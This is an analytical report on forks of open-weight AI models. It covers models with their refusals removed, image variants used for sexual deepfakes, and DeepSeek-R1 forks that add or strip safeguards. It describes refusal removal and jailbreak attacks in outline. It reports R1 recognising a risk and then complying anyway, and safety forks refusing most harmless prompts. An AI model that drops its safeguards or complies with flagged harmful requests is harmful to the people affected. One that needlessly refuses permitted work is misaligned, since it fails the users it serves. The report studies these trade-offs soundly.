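There are several objections to comparing these models with tools. A knife can harm people other than its owner, and so can a model that writes scams or malware. A model can also encourage its user, which a knife or a toaster cannot. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, worries more about this encouragement than about the information models provide. He told NPR that some abliterated models respond to a bomb plan with cheerful approval, which could push an isolated person further.

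Hartford's point about curiosity is stronger for a single user than for public distribution. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from offering finished models to everyone. His objection was stronger in 2023, when making a fork took expertise, than it is now that the Financial Times can modify a Llama model in under ten minutes without special hardware. But someone who would never modify a model might still download a modified one or open an application that uses it.

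Cultural variety is an argument for models with different rules, which users can have without first removing every safeguard. Sokhansanj suggests training that adapts to the values of a community or an individual, so that people do not feel compelled to use a fully uncensored model. Hartford could reply that somebody would still have to decide which values are on offer. His argument about a neutral starting point also depends on people adding their own rules, which nothing obliges them to do. Some of the malicious applications that 10a Labs found run on his Dolphin models, and their makers used prompts and connected software to make the models more useful for attacks.

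### Would people stop using forks if the originals refused less?

If needless refusals drive people to forks, developers could win some of those users back by making their own models less cautious. The best test would be to compare downloads of a model family's forks before and after its developer reduced refusals, or downloads of forks made from strict and permissive models of similar quality. None of the studies described here did either, so the evidence is indirect.

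People make uncensored forks even of permissive models. The DeepSeek model that complied with 39% of Sokhansanj's unsafe requests has an uncensored version, which complied with more of them. Mistral-7B-v0.1 also has an uncensored version, although it never had safeguards. These examples do not show how many people preferred the forks to the original models.

Fork makers mostly seem to choose popular models. Qwen models accounted for 16.6% of the fork repositories that Sokhansanj dates to before March 2025 and 32.1% of later ones, as Chinese models gained users around the world. 10a Labs also concludes that makers choose Qwen mainly because it is widely used. The strictness of Qwen's safeguards could also have contributed, because the original Qwen models complied with even fewer of Sokhansanj's requests than Llama did. Popularity and strictness rose together, so repository counts cannot separate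 their effects.

People's reasons for using forks suggest that demand would fall only partly if the original models stopped refusing harmless requests. A novelist or a document-processing firm might return to the original, especially if the fork occasionally gives nonsensical answers. A criminal would not, because developers still intend to refuse the requests he cares about, and many security testers are in the same position. People who share Hartford's view of ownership object to the developer deciding what a model refuses, however lenient the developer is. How much a developer could gain therefore depends on how many users belong to each group, which can't be determined from download counts or lists of applications.

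## Have community versions of image generators overtaken the originals?

Taken together, community versions of image generators come close to the originals in downloads, and in one popular family they may be ahead. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, studied Stable Diffusion, from Stability AI, and Flux, from Black Forest Labs, two families of open-weight models that turn a written description into a picture. Their figures for monthly downloads on Hugging Face date from around the end of 2024:

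| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular originals | about 5 million (versions 1.5 and XL) | 1.1–1.2 million (Flux.1-Dev) |
| Community variants | 4.4 million (3,872 models) | 2.3 million (1,286 models) |
| Variants with sexual names | 412,000 (178 models) | 291,000 (44 models) |
| Variants named for a real person | 2,300 (11 models) | 76,000 (186 models) |

The researchers meant to exclude plain copies and quantised versions of the originals. If the total for variants nevertheless included Flux.1-Dev's own page, the remaining variants would have about 1.2 million downloads, roughly as many as the original. On the other hand, the search covered only names containing "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux", so it missed any fine-tune with a different name.

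Variants can do well as a group even if no single one is popular. The average Stable Diffusion variant had about 1,100 downloads a month, while version 1.5 had more than 3 million. Only about a tenth of the variants' downloads went to models with sexual names, so most of the downloads have no obvious connection with safeguards. The table is therefore good evidence that people use modified image models, but weaker evidence that they do so to escape a developer's restrictions.

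### The filtered release of 2022

Stable Diffusion 2.0 is a more direct test, because its developer deliberately restricted a popular model. Stability AI released it in November 2022 after removing most sexual images from the training data. Microsoft's catalogue page for version 2.1 mentions a detector that scores how likely each image is to be unsafe, and a "conservative" threshold of 0.1. That setting discards many images that are probably harmless.

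According to Fortune (2022), Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the company had to choose between preventing images of children and preventing pornography. A model that can draw both can presumably combine them.

Many users were angry. Artnet News reported that one asked on the company's Discord server, "What happened to being a snapshot of the internet?" A moderator of another Discord group told The Decoder that nobody blocks an artist's brush from drawing anything. Mostaque replied that users could fine-tune the model on sexual material themselves. Some users expected that to happen, and Creative Bloq quotes one who told the others not to "freak out" because nude celebrities would soon be possible again.

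Putting the material back takes more work than removing a refusal from a language model, because the fork's maker has to supply images of what the model never learned. But unhappy users could keep using version 1.5, which was free and already on their computers, instead of waiting for a fork.

Many people evidently kept using Stable Diffusion 1.5 after versions 2.0 and 2.1 came out. It still had over 3 million monthly downloads two years later. The next most downloaded Stable Diffusion model was XL, a later release with about 2 million, so versions 2.0 and 2.1 must each have had fewer.

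The download history in *Economies of Open Intelligence* also supports this. Its all-time top ten, which counts only downloads within a year of a model's creation, includes XL with 1.4% of the total but neither 2.0 nor 2.1. A second top ten, for models created between August 2024 and August 2025, ranks version 1.5 second with 2.4%, and an "archive" copy accounts for another 1.1%. Version 1.5 dates from 2022, so the second-place page must be a new upload. The original pages for the 2.x versions were too old to qualify for this second list, so their absence from it means little.

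The filtered release therefore lost to an older, unfiltered version of Stable Diffusion at least as much as to any fork. When a developer removes something from an open-weight model, the new version has to compete with copies that still include it.

It is unclear how much of the loss came from the sexual filter, because version 2.0 also made it harder to depict celebrities or imitate particular artists. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* identifies the loss of artists' names as the change that angered people most. Stability AI said it had not removed the artists' work and that the difference came from how the new version encoded text. Users who wanted to imitate an artist's style had as much reason to stay with 1.5 as users who wanted nudity.

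Safe Stable Diffusion, a research release, added safeguards for people who wanted *more* protection. In the forum thread *Stable Diffusion v2*, someone who ran a picture-posting Twitter bot was looking for a safety filter for 2.0 and noticed that Safe Stable Diffusion seemed to use a different base model. He was the sort of user who might adopt such a fork, but it did not offer the newest version, which he wanted. Safe Stable Diffusion is also missing from both top tens in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, though that sets only a very loose upper limit on its use.

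### Are image models just easier to modify?

The most obvious explanation for the success of image variants is that they are cheap to make. Hawkins and colleagues cite a tutorial's claim that a working add-on for an image model can be trained in 15 minutes on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. They also connect a jump in uploads with the August 2024 release of Flux, which was better than earlier open models and cheap to customise.

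However, language models are also easy to modify and run. Automated tools remove their refusals just as quickly, and many popular language forks fit on a home computer.

The form of the modification matters more. Most community work on image models comes as a LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), a kind of adapter. Suppose one layer of the original model multiplies its input by a matrix *W* with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, which makes a million weights. A LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

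$$W' = W + BA$$

If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, the maker trains only 16,000 numbers for that layer. The file is small, and a user can load several files at once by adding each file's product to *W*, perhaps one for a watercolour style and another for a type of armour.

A LoRA does nothing without a base model to attach to, which makes it harder to say whether community versions have overtaken the originals. Somebody who downloads thirty LoRAs and one original model adds thirty downloads to the community's count and one to the original's, but still uses the original. The base model may itself be a fork, though. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that most of the LoRAs it examined were meant for two pornographic image generators.

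LoRAs also give users a reason to stay with an old model. Each one adjusts a particular set of weights, so a collection made for version 1.5 would not simply carry over to a successor with different weights. This probably helped version 1.5 keep users after 2.0 came out, and it would have helped even if 2.0 had been equally permissive.

Language models can use LoRAs too, but this advantage applies to them only partly. People who make images keep wanting new subjects and styles, and no single fine-tune can supply them all. Someone who wants a language model to refuse less needs only one change, which a finished fork already contains.

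### How much of the demand is sexual?

Estimates vary widely. In the table above, models with sexual names received 9% of Hugging Face downloads of Stable Diffusion variants and 13% of those of Flux variants. These figures are minimums because uploaders may choose innocent names to comply with a site's rules.

*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), by researchers at Stanford and Indiana University, analysed "bounties", requests that users post with a reward, on Civitai, a hub that specialises in image models. Most bounties asked for a LoRA, a tool that the buyer can reuse and share, rather than a finished picture. More than half of the requests were for sexually explicit content, according to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*. Bounties may exaggerate the sexual share of ordinary use, because people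 are likely to offer rewards for things they cannot already find. In a dispute that 404 Media covered, one Civitai user put sexual content at 90% of the site, while the chief executive said that less than 20% was even "PG-13 or above".

On Hugging Face, image model variants with sexual names were downloaded more on average than variants in general. Flux variants with sexual names averaged about 6,600 monthly downloads, compared with 1,800 for all Flux variants. For Stable Diffusion, the ratio was about two to one.

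By contrast, deepfake models, which produce realistic pictures of identifiable people, are numerous but average few downloads each. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 Civitai models tagged "Celebrity", with 14.9 million downloads in total between November 2022 and December 2024, or about 430 per model. The people depicted included an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers. The researchers also checked a smaller set of models by hand. They found that 96% of the deepfake models in that set depicted women, and they found no sign that any of the people depicted had consented. Civitai LoRAs of real people in the set averaged about 800 downloads, compared with about 1,300 for the other Civitai LoRAs.

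The market for deepfakes consists of many models with small audiences, but it grew quickly, reaching almost 2,400 new "Celebrity" models in December 2024. In that month, 44% of the new Flux LoRAs in the Civitai sample depicted identifiable people. These models add an ability the original lacked, which is not quite the same as removing a safeguard.

People also want sexual content from language models, but few of the applications 10a Labs found were for that purpose. Novelists can also get a good deal of fiction from an ordinary chatbot, while an image model trained on hardly any nudity cannot draw it well.

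### Does a specialised hub matter?

Civitai is designed for derivative models. Users can search by tag, tip creators and generate images on the site with a currency called Buzz. Tips do little to explain the supply, at least of deepfake models, since all the "Celebrity" models together had earned only about $1,500. A few enthusiasts make many of these models, and one account had uploaded 975.

Sexual models in general don't seem to need a specialised hub. Those in the Hugging Face sample were downloaded about 703,000 times a month, while the sexual LoRAs in the Civitai sample had been downloaded 730,000 times in total. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the Hugging Face sample also includes complete fine-tunes and automated software may inflate its counts. Deepfake models depended much more on Civitai, which had 1,884 of them in the hand-checked set, compared with 197 on Hugging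 Face. This is probably because searching by tag is the easiest way to find one obscure person among thousands.

Language models have no hub quite like this. Hosts such as Featherless and Venice.ai offer uncensored models, but a user who needs one general-purpose fork has less use for a catalogue of thousands of models.

### What happened when payment companies objected?

Civitai's size made it dependent on businesses that could refuse to deal with it. In January 2025 payment processors told the company to remove all sexual content or lose its ability to take payments, according to a Civitai notice (2025). Civitai tried to compromise by banning several kinds of extreme content and limiting the visibility of real people's likenesses, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. The processor left anyway, and card payments stopped on 23 May,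 as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported. That month Civitai banned all models of real people, citing new laws in the United States and Europe among its reasons, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art, a similar site, also "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models because of the same pressure. Stability AI then prohibited sexually explicit uses of its models from 31 July 2025, and Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would remove the company's core models from its own image generator. A developer's licence can thus restrict what a host offers, though it has little practical effect on a copy that someone runs at home.

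By Civitai's own count, the number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September. But the remaining ways to pay, such as gift cards and cryptocurrency, were inconvenient, and until October users could still make sexual images with Buzz they had earned for free. *Beyond the Peak* (2025), an analysis by one user, found that users published 12% fewer images in the first four days of July than they had on average in the same days of March to June. Four days are a small sample, and one of them was a US holiday. If both figures are roughly right, many people stopped paying but kept using the site.

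Before Civitai deleted the deepfake models, volunteers organised on Discord to save copies, and over 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15% of the "Celebrity" models on Civitai at the end of 2024, though perhaps a larger share of the downloads if the volunteers saved the popular ones first. A public search tool helped people find the copies. When Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of such models in July 2025, the company removed some but did not ban the accounts that had uploaded the most.

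The re-uploads kept the files available, but it is less clear whether users followed them. Casual users may have dropped out, because an archive of obscure file names is harder to browse than a tagged catalogue with sample pictures. Some demand stayed on Civitai, since Biometric Update reports that old requests for deepfakes, and the responses to them, were still visible there in early 2026.

In the longer term, Civitai split its business, opening a separate site without sexual content in October 2025 that could accept card payments. *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, an advertisement by its competitor Sogni, says that the full catalogue moved to another site that accepts only cryptocurrency in April 2026, and that many creators have been looking for a new host since. Sogni wants to host them, so its account of their unhappiness calls for some caution. Hugging Face still hosted tools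 for the same purpose. *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, July 2026) reported that most of the models one group of researchers investigated there would produce sexual deepfakes without the subject's consent.

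## Have forks with added or replaced safeguards found users?

Forks that refuse harmful requests more reliably than the original seem to have very few users. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with weak protection against harmful requests and strong political censorship, so other developers had two reasons to change it. Of the three altered versions with public download counts, the most downloaded had the censorship removed but no protection added. The two with added protection had a few hundred downloads a month, while the original had hundreds of thousands or millions.

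### Why change DeepSeek-R1?

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out its working before it answers. Curiosity's *DeepSeek R1*, a reference page on the model, describes it as the first from outside the leading laboratories to credibly match OpenAI's o1 in maths and reasoning. R1's MIT licence lets anyone modify and republish the model.

R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 1,340 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so most people can use it only through a hosting company. For smaller machines, DeepSeek also published six "distilled" models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. It made these by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on text that R1 generated.

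*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's behaviour, found that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts. It also found some evidence that R1 was much less safe than V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. It calls the harmful answers unsurprising because R1 had not had extensive safety training. In *RealSafe-R1* (2025), Zhang, Zeng and colleagues observed that R1 often identified a risk in its reasoning and then complied anyway. When a user asked how to hold a large event without alerting the police, R1 questioned whether the plan was legal and then recommended encrypted messaging.

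R1 tended to give the Chinese government's position on political subjects. When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, it restated China's claim to Taiwan and made no financial prediction, according to eWeek.

### Replacing the official answers

Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, released a fork called R1 1776 on 18 February 2025. According to *R1 1776*, an entry in the directory There's AI For That, the company identified about 300 censored topics, collected about 40,000 user prompts in several languages, and trained R1 on factual answers to them. When asked about Taiwan and Nvidia, the fork discussed how China might retaliate with export bans or cyberattacks.

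On the *R1 1776* model page, Perplexity describes a test with more than 1,000 examples, in which human annotators and language models judged how often the fork evaded questions. The company also reports that the fork matched R1 in maths and reasoning. It says it aimed to remove censorship, and it gives no results for harmful requests.

Microsoft tried to do both in MAI-DS-R1, which it released in April 2025. Its model page lists about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics with reported biases and 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, a public training dataset, so about three quarters of the training examples dealt with bias and censorship. According to the model's listing in Microsoft's Azure catalogue, R1 itself generated the reasoning and answers for both sets.

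Microsoft tested both forks on 3,300 prompts about blocked topics in 11 languages. Each answered 99.3% of them, and MAI-DS-R1's answers were more relevant. (The model page reads "blocked 99.3%", evidently a slip for "unblocked".) On 320 harmful requests from the public HarmBench set, MAI-DS-R1 produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1 1776.

MAI-DS-R1 also performed about as well as R1 on general tests, whereas R1 1776 did significantly worse on a set of maths problems in Chinese. This conflicts with Perplexity's claim that its changes had no effect on reasoning, though Perplexity may not have tested maths in Chinese. Microsoft was comparing its own product with a competitor's, which is a reason for some caution about its results.

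### Adding refusals to the smaller models

RealSafe-R1 comes from Tsinghua University, the Chinese company RealAI and two other universities. To make R1's distilled models refuse harmful requests, Zhang and colleagues gave R1 harmful prompts, told it to refuse when the risk was obvious, and discarded every answer without an explicit refusal. This left 10,000 answers to direct requests and 5,000 to jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's safeguards. They then fine-tuned five distilled models on these 15,000 examples.

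The models became much safer. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the largest model's score fell from 0.25 to 0 for direct requests and from 0.73 to 0.27 under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewording the request.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training barely affected ability, and the average score rose for four of the five models. But that average includes TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and all five models improved on it. Without TruthfulQA, the average for maths, science and programming falls by about one or two points for four of the models and rises by about one for the fifth. A loss this small might not deter anyone, and some of it may be chance, since one of the maths tests has only 30 problems.

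Needless refusals are a bigger problem. XSTest, another test, includes safe prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The table shows how the five models did before and after the training:

| Weights (billions) | Unsafe prompts fully refused | Safe prompts fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35.5% → 85.5% | 78.4% → 18.4% |
| 7 | 35.5% → 98.0% | 90.0% → 9.6% |
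| 8 | 24.5% → 87.0% | 90.8% → 56.8% |
| 14 | 24.5% → 87.0% | 94.0% → 74.8% |
| 32 | 26.5% → 81.0% | 94.0% → 79.2% |

The model with 7 billion weights refused 98% of the unsafe prompts and 89% of the safe ones, so it barely distinguished between them. That makes it hard to accept Zhang and colleagues' description of the increase in refusals of safe prompts as "slight". The likely cause is that every training example ended in a refusal, so the models never practised answering innocent questions that sound dangerous. Most real customers seldom ask such questions, so XSTest exaggerates how often a fork would annoy them. Still, a firm would have little reason to offer the 7-billion version to the public when the original answers nearly everything.

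### A fork that adds political censorship

Huawei and Zhejiang University announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe in September 2025. *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the model is meant to avoid toxic speech, incitement to crime and politically sensitive content. The model therefore adds safeguards against harm and strengthens the censorship that Perplexity and Microsoft removed.

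Zhejiang University and Huawei trained DeepSeek's full-size R1 on Chinese and English data based on laws and "core values", according to their project page, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers its trainers want. The Standard reported that they used 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips and that DeepSeek had no apparent part in the work.

Huawei claims that the fork blocks nearly 100% of threats of 14 common kinds, but only a little over 40% of jailbreak attempts. Gizmodo reports that Huawei also claims the fork lost only about 1% of the original's performance.

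People may use this fork more because of regulation than because they prefer it. According to The Standard, Chinese regulators require domestic models, and the applications built on them, to reflect "socialist values" before release. A Chinese company that needs approval for a chatbot might choose DeepSeek-R1-Safe for that reason. However, running it takes at least eight of Huawei's Atlas servers, which rules out hobbyists and most small firms.

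### How many people downloaded the forks?

The following are Hugging Face's figures for downloads over the previous month:

| Model | Released | Monthly downloads |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 1.21 million (late 2025); 9.24 million (July 2026) |
| R1 1776 | February 2025 | 12,100 (November 2025) |
| MAI-DS-R1 | April 2025 | 284 (October 2025); 285 (July 2026) |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | April 2025 | 349 (August 2026) |

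The figures for the original model come from a DeepSeek collection page and *AI Models*, a list of favourites by the user KoolKatC. The figures for the forks come from Perplexity's and Microsoft's pages and from *RealSafe-R1-7B*, a copy of that model's page. DeepSeek-R1-Safe's developers put its weights on ModelScope, a Chinese hub, so Hugging Face's counter doesn't cover them.

In late 2025, Perplexity's R1 1776 had about 1% as many downloads as the original DeepSeek-R1, and MAI-DS-R1 had about one for every 4,300 of the original's. At some point in 2025, R1 1776 had 57,030 monthly downloads. That figure probably dates from soon after its release, in which case its monthly downloads had fallen by almost four fifths by November.

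The download count for the original R1 varies widely. Two more users' lists show 7.74 million in August 2026 (nmhp16, in *Generative-AIs*) and 777,000 in September (MD-J1, in *Models*). Millions of people are unlikely to have abandoned R1 within a month, so automated software probably accounts for much of the August total. The September figure is still about 1,800 times the combined July total for MAI-DS-R1 and its lower-precision copy, which accounted for 141 of those downloads, so only an enormous counting error would change the conclusion.

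R1 1776 looks more popular when measured by likes. In November 2025 it had 2,280 likes, about 18% of the 12,900 that R1 had at around the same time. Likes accumulate, so the total still reflects the publicity around its release. Some people may also have liked it as a protest against censorship without intending to run a 671-billion-parameter model.

The fair comparison for RealSafe-R1 is with the distilled models, though no published pair of figures matches in both model size and date. DeepSeek's most popular distilled model on that collection page, with 32 billion weights, had 2.47 million monthly downloads in late 2025. Soon after release, RealAI's *RealSafe-R1-8B* had 23 and *RealSafe-R1-14B* had 13. The 7-billion version had 349 over a year later, which is higher but still very low. That version also refused most of the safe prompts, so some of its downloads may come from researchers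 studying it.

These forks also have far fewer downloads than forks that remove safeguards. The uncensored Gemma 4 fork described earlier had 437,000 downloads, over a thousand times as many as MAI-DS-R1. Part of the gap is due to the Gemma fork being small enough to run on a home computer, but the RealSafe models are small too, so size cannot explain all of it.

### Does hosted use change the picture?

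Download counts exclude hosted use, which matters more for a model as large as R1. Perplexity offered R1 1776 through Sonar, its paid API, and Microsoft offered MAI-DS-R1 in its Azure catalogue. Neither listing includes customer numbers, so either fork could have many more users than its downloads suggest.

Outside Microsoft, though, hosting companies seem to have lost interest in MAI-DS-R1. Its Hugging Face page listed no hosting company in October 2025, and according to OpenRouter's *Microsoft AI* page, no provider there has served it since 12 December 2025. A company with many paying customers for the fork would have had a reason to keep serving it.

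R1 1776 attracted more interest from other developers. Its page lists 12 quantised versions, 11 further fine-tunes and 48 Spaces, which are small web applications on Hugging Face, so some of its users must have reached it through pages other than Perplexity's.

In autumn 2025, R1 1776 had over 40 times as many downloads as Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1, which is surprising because MAI-DS-R1 looks like the better product. In Microsoft's tests, it was just as good at answering censored questions, safer, and better at maths in Chinese. R1 1776 may have been more popular because it came out two months earlier, when R1 was still new, and had a memorable name. People looking for an uncensored model may also have disliked the idea of extra refusals. The download counts don't show how much each of these factors mattered, but they do show that better safety scores did not make up for MAI-DS-R1's disadvantages.

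### How long did each fork stay up to date?

DeepSeek released an improved R1, called R1-0528, on 28 May 2025. By then R1 1776 had been out for 99 days and MAI-DS-R1 for about six weeks. In August DeepSeek released V3.1, which could answer with or without written reasoning and so replaced both V3 and R1. DeepSeek-R1-Safe appeared about four weeks later, when its base model was already out of date.

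RealSafe-R1 also came out about six weeks before R1-0528, but most of its base models had no direct successor. DeepSeek released only one new distilled model with R1-0528, which had 8 billion parameters.

Perplexity and Microsoft do not seem to have applied their changes to DeepSeek's newer models. In November 2025 Perplexity's account still had only R1 1776 and a distilled version of it, both last updated in February. In July 2026 Microsoft's collection for MAI-DS-R1 had only the fork and its lower-precision copy. Both models' pages show an update in December 2025, but the pages of several unrelated Microsoft models do too, which suggests routine maintenance. Anyone who wanted DeepSeek's improvements therefore had to give up the fork's changes. A later section explains why a maker has to redo these changes for each release.

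Age does not fully explain the low counts, however. The original R1 still had millions of monthly downloads in the summer of 2026, even though Dell's catalogue of models for businesses had marked it as deprecated. Automated software may account for most of these downloads, but anyone still choosing R1 could have chosen a fork of it without getting an older model, and few seem to have done so.

### What this means for volunteers

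The best-known forks in this group all came from companies, some of them working with universities. These makers had advantages that volunteers lack, such as their own hosting services, press coverage and, in Huawei's case, a thousand chips. Microsoft's safer version of R1 attracted only a few hundred downloads a month, so a hobbyist offering the same model would probably attract fewer.

A volunteer can sometimes make such a fork, at least of a small model. Training RealSafe-R1 took a single pass through 15,000 examples written by another model. It would be harder to show that the fork was safer without being tiresome to use. A hobbyist who removes refusals can check the result with a few forbidden questions, but someone who adds them has to test many harmful requests, disguised versions of those requests, and harmless questions that sound alarming.

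Companies may also lose interest in a fork sooner than volunteers would. Microsoft and Perplexity both have other products to sell, and they may no longer need a fork of a competitor's model once it has attracted publicity. Volunteers could maintain a fork for years, but none of the safeguard-added forks described here is an independent, actively maintained community project.

### Research checkpoints

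Researchers also publish "checkpoints", saved copies of a model's weights, with papers on safety training. *STAR-1*, from the UCSC-VLAA research group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, includes five safety-trained versions of DeepSeek's distilled models. Together they had 399 monthly downloads in July 2026. The group also published 915 "benign" examples, presumably to limit needless refusals like those RealSafe-R1 learned.

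In July 2026, Microsoft released two checkpoints called HARC, which are versions of a Llama and a Qwen model trained to refuse harmful requests more robustly. About three weeks later, the Llama version had 566 downloads and the Qwen version had 555. Because the figures are so close, many of the downloads probably came from people or programs that fetched both.

Researchers repeating each other's experiments would probably produce about a few hundred downloads. Microsoft's name does not seem to have deterred users, because Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a small chat model on the same account, had 960,000 downloads.

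A firm that runs a chatbot has even less reason to switch to a model hardened against *tampering*, because its customers never have access to the weights.

### Why an operator might prefer a filter

An operator can also add protection without changing the main model by running a guard model alongside it. Meta's Llama Guard labels a request or an answer safe or unsafe and identifies the kind of harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard applies a policy that the operator writes in ordinary language. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion weights, and one version checks an answer while the main model is still writing it.

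Suppose a bank uses Heron, Alder's hypothetical chat model, to answer customers. If the bank adopts a fork with added safeguards and Alder then releases Heron 2, the bank has to stay with the old model, wait for someone to make a new fork, or give up the added safeguards. If it uses a separate guard model as a filter instead, it can switch to Heron 2 and keep the filter. If customers complain about needless refusals, the bank can change the filter's rules, whereas it would have to retrain a fork that refuses too much. The filter can also record what it blocks, which may help if a regulator asks.

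Filters also have drawbacks. Running a guard model on every message takes time and computing power. One with 8 billion weights would double the memory the bank needs for Heron, but add only about 1% to the memory for R1. A guard model also makes mistakes, and it cannot rewrite a bad answer into a careful one. A well-trained fork could decline the dangerous part of a request and help with the rest.

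But an operator who adopts a fork may still need a filter. Microsoft advises developers who use MAI-DS-R1 to add content filtering and continuous monitoring, even though it trained the fork to be safer. An operator who follows this advice will run a filter with or without the fork, so the fork is worth adopting only if it prevents harm that the filter would miss.

This could plausibly explain the forks' low numbers, but the counts above do not show whether guard models have more users. Even download figures would be weak evidence, because they exclude hosted use here too.

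A filter can block a model's answers, so it competes directly with RealSafe-R1 and with the safety training in MAI-DS-R1. But it cannot supply answers that the model won't give, such as a straight answer from R1 about Taiwan. Users who want one have to prompt cleverly, change the weights or choose another model. This may help explain why R1 1776 had more users than the other forks of R1, and why forks that remove refusals do so much better than forks that add them.

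## What can the original developer afford that a fork cannot?

The original developer can afford pre-training, extensive safety testing and staff to repeat this work for every new model. A fork gets the results of pre-training free, but it has to pay for testing and staff itself. This expense barely hinders people who want to remove safeguards, but it is a serious obstacle for people who want to add them.

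### What training costs

Developers usually report training compute in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 2.1 million for the larger of its two open-weight models. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a study of automated research tools, quotes DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million for DeepSeek-V3. The model in *Olmo 3* (2025) has only 32 billion weights, but its developers kept a cluster of 1,024 chips for about 56 days. That comes to 1.38 million GPU-hours, or $2.75 million at their assumed price of $2 an hour. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a cheaper model that took about 250,000 GPU-hours and €500,000.

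Independent fine-tunes use much less compute. Nous Research makes its Hermes models by further training other companies' weights. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports 71,616 GPU-hours for the largest version, and *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 2,086 for its predecessor. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists training stages that total about 53,000 GPU-hours.

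Removing refusals takes almost no compute by comparison. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that automated removal on models with 22 to 32 billion weights took a median of 18 minutes on one chip with the simpler methods and 81 minutes with a more elaborate one.

The last column of the table divides gpt-oss-120b's GPU-hours by those in each row.

| Model | Type | GPU-hours | What the figure covers | Ratio |
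|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Original | 2,788,000 | Full training of the final model | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Original | 2,100,000 | Final training run | 1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Original | 1,376,000 | All cluster time, including trials and evaluation | 1.5 |
| EngGPT2 | Original | 250,000 | All training stages | 8.4 |
| Hermes 4 405B | Fine-tune | 71,616 | Final training run | 29 |
| Indic-first model | Continued training | 53,227 | Released version only, without tests or discarded runs | 39 |
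| Hermes 4 70B | Fine-tune | 12,864 | Final training run | 163 |
| Hermes 4 14B | Fine-tune | 4,454 | Final training run | 471 |
| Hermes 3 405B | Fine-tune | 2,086 | Final training run | 1,007 |
| Hermes 3 8B | Fine-tune | 147 | Final training run | 14,286 |
| Refusal removal, slower method | Fork | 1.35 | Automated search, without evaluation | 1.6 million |
| Refusal removal, faster methods | Fork | 0.3 | Automated search, without evaluation | 7 million |

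These ratios are rough, because the developers used different chips. The B200 chips used for Hermes 4 do more computation per hour than the older H100s used for gpt-oss. Most of the figures also leave out failed experiments. The Olmo 3 figure is more complete, since it includes repeated trials of post-training and at least a day lost to instability. It also counts all 1,024 chips for the whole period, although the first nine and a half days of pre-training used only half of them.

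The most direct comparison in the table is between Olmo 3 and the refusal removals, because one of the models Young modified was Olmo 3.1, an updated version with the same number of weights. Making Olmo 3 took about 4.6 million times as many GPU-hours as a typical removal with the faster methods.

A fine-tune that tries to compete on ability can take much more compute. The largest Hermes 4 model took 34 times as many GPU-hours to train as the largest Hermes 3 model, although both started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For Hermes 4, Teknium and colleagues taught the model to reason at length, which requires much longer training examples.

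### What does a fork inherit?

A fork's maker avoids most of the computing that the original developer had to do. Post-training took about 4,000 of EngGPT2's 250,000 GPU-hours (1.6%) and about nine of Olmo 3's 56 days (16%). A developer who starts from a base model therefore skips at least four fifths of the work, and one who starts from a finished chat model skips nearly all of it.

Forking a finished model instead of its base model is becoming more valuable as post-training grows more elaborate. For its V4 models, DeepSeek (2026) trained a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. A fork of the finished V4 keeps the benefit of this training. A developer who started from the V4 base model would have to repeat the process or accept a weaker model.

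Data is also easier for a fork's developers to obtain than the difference in scale suggests. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, about 1,700 times as many as the 19 billion in the Hermes 4 dataset. But other models wrote most of the Hermes 4 text, and further models and about a thousand automatic checkers rejected bad answers. RealSafe-R1 needed only 15,000 examples.

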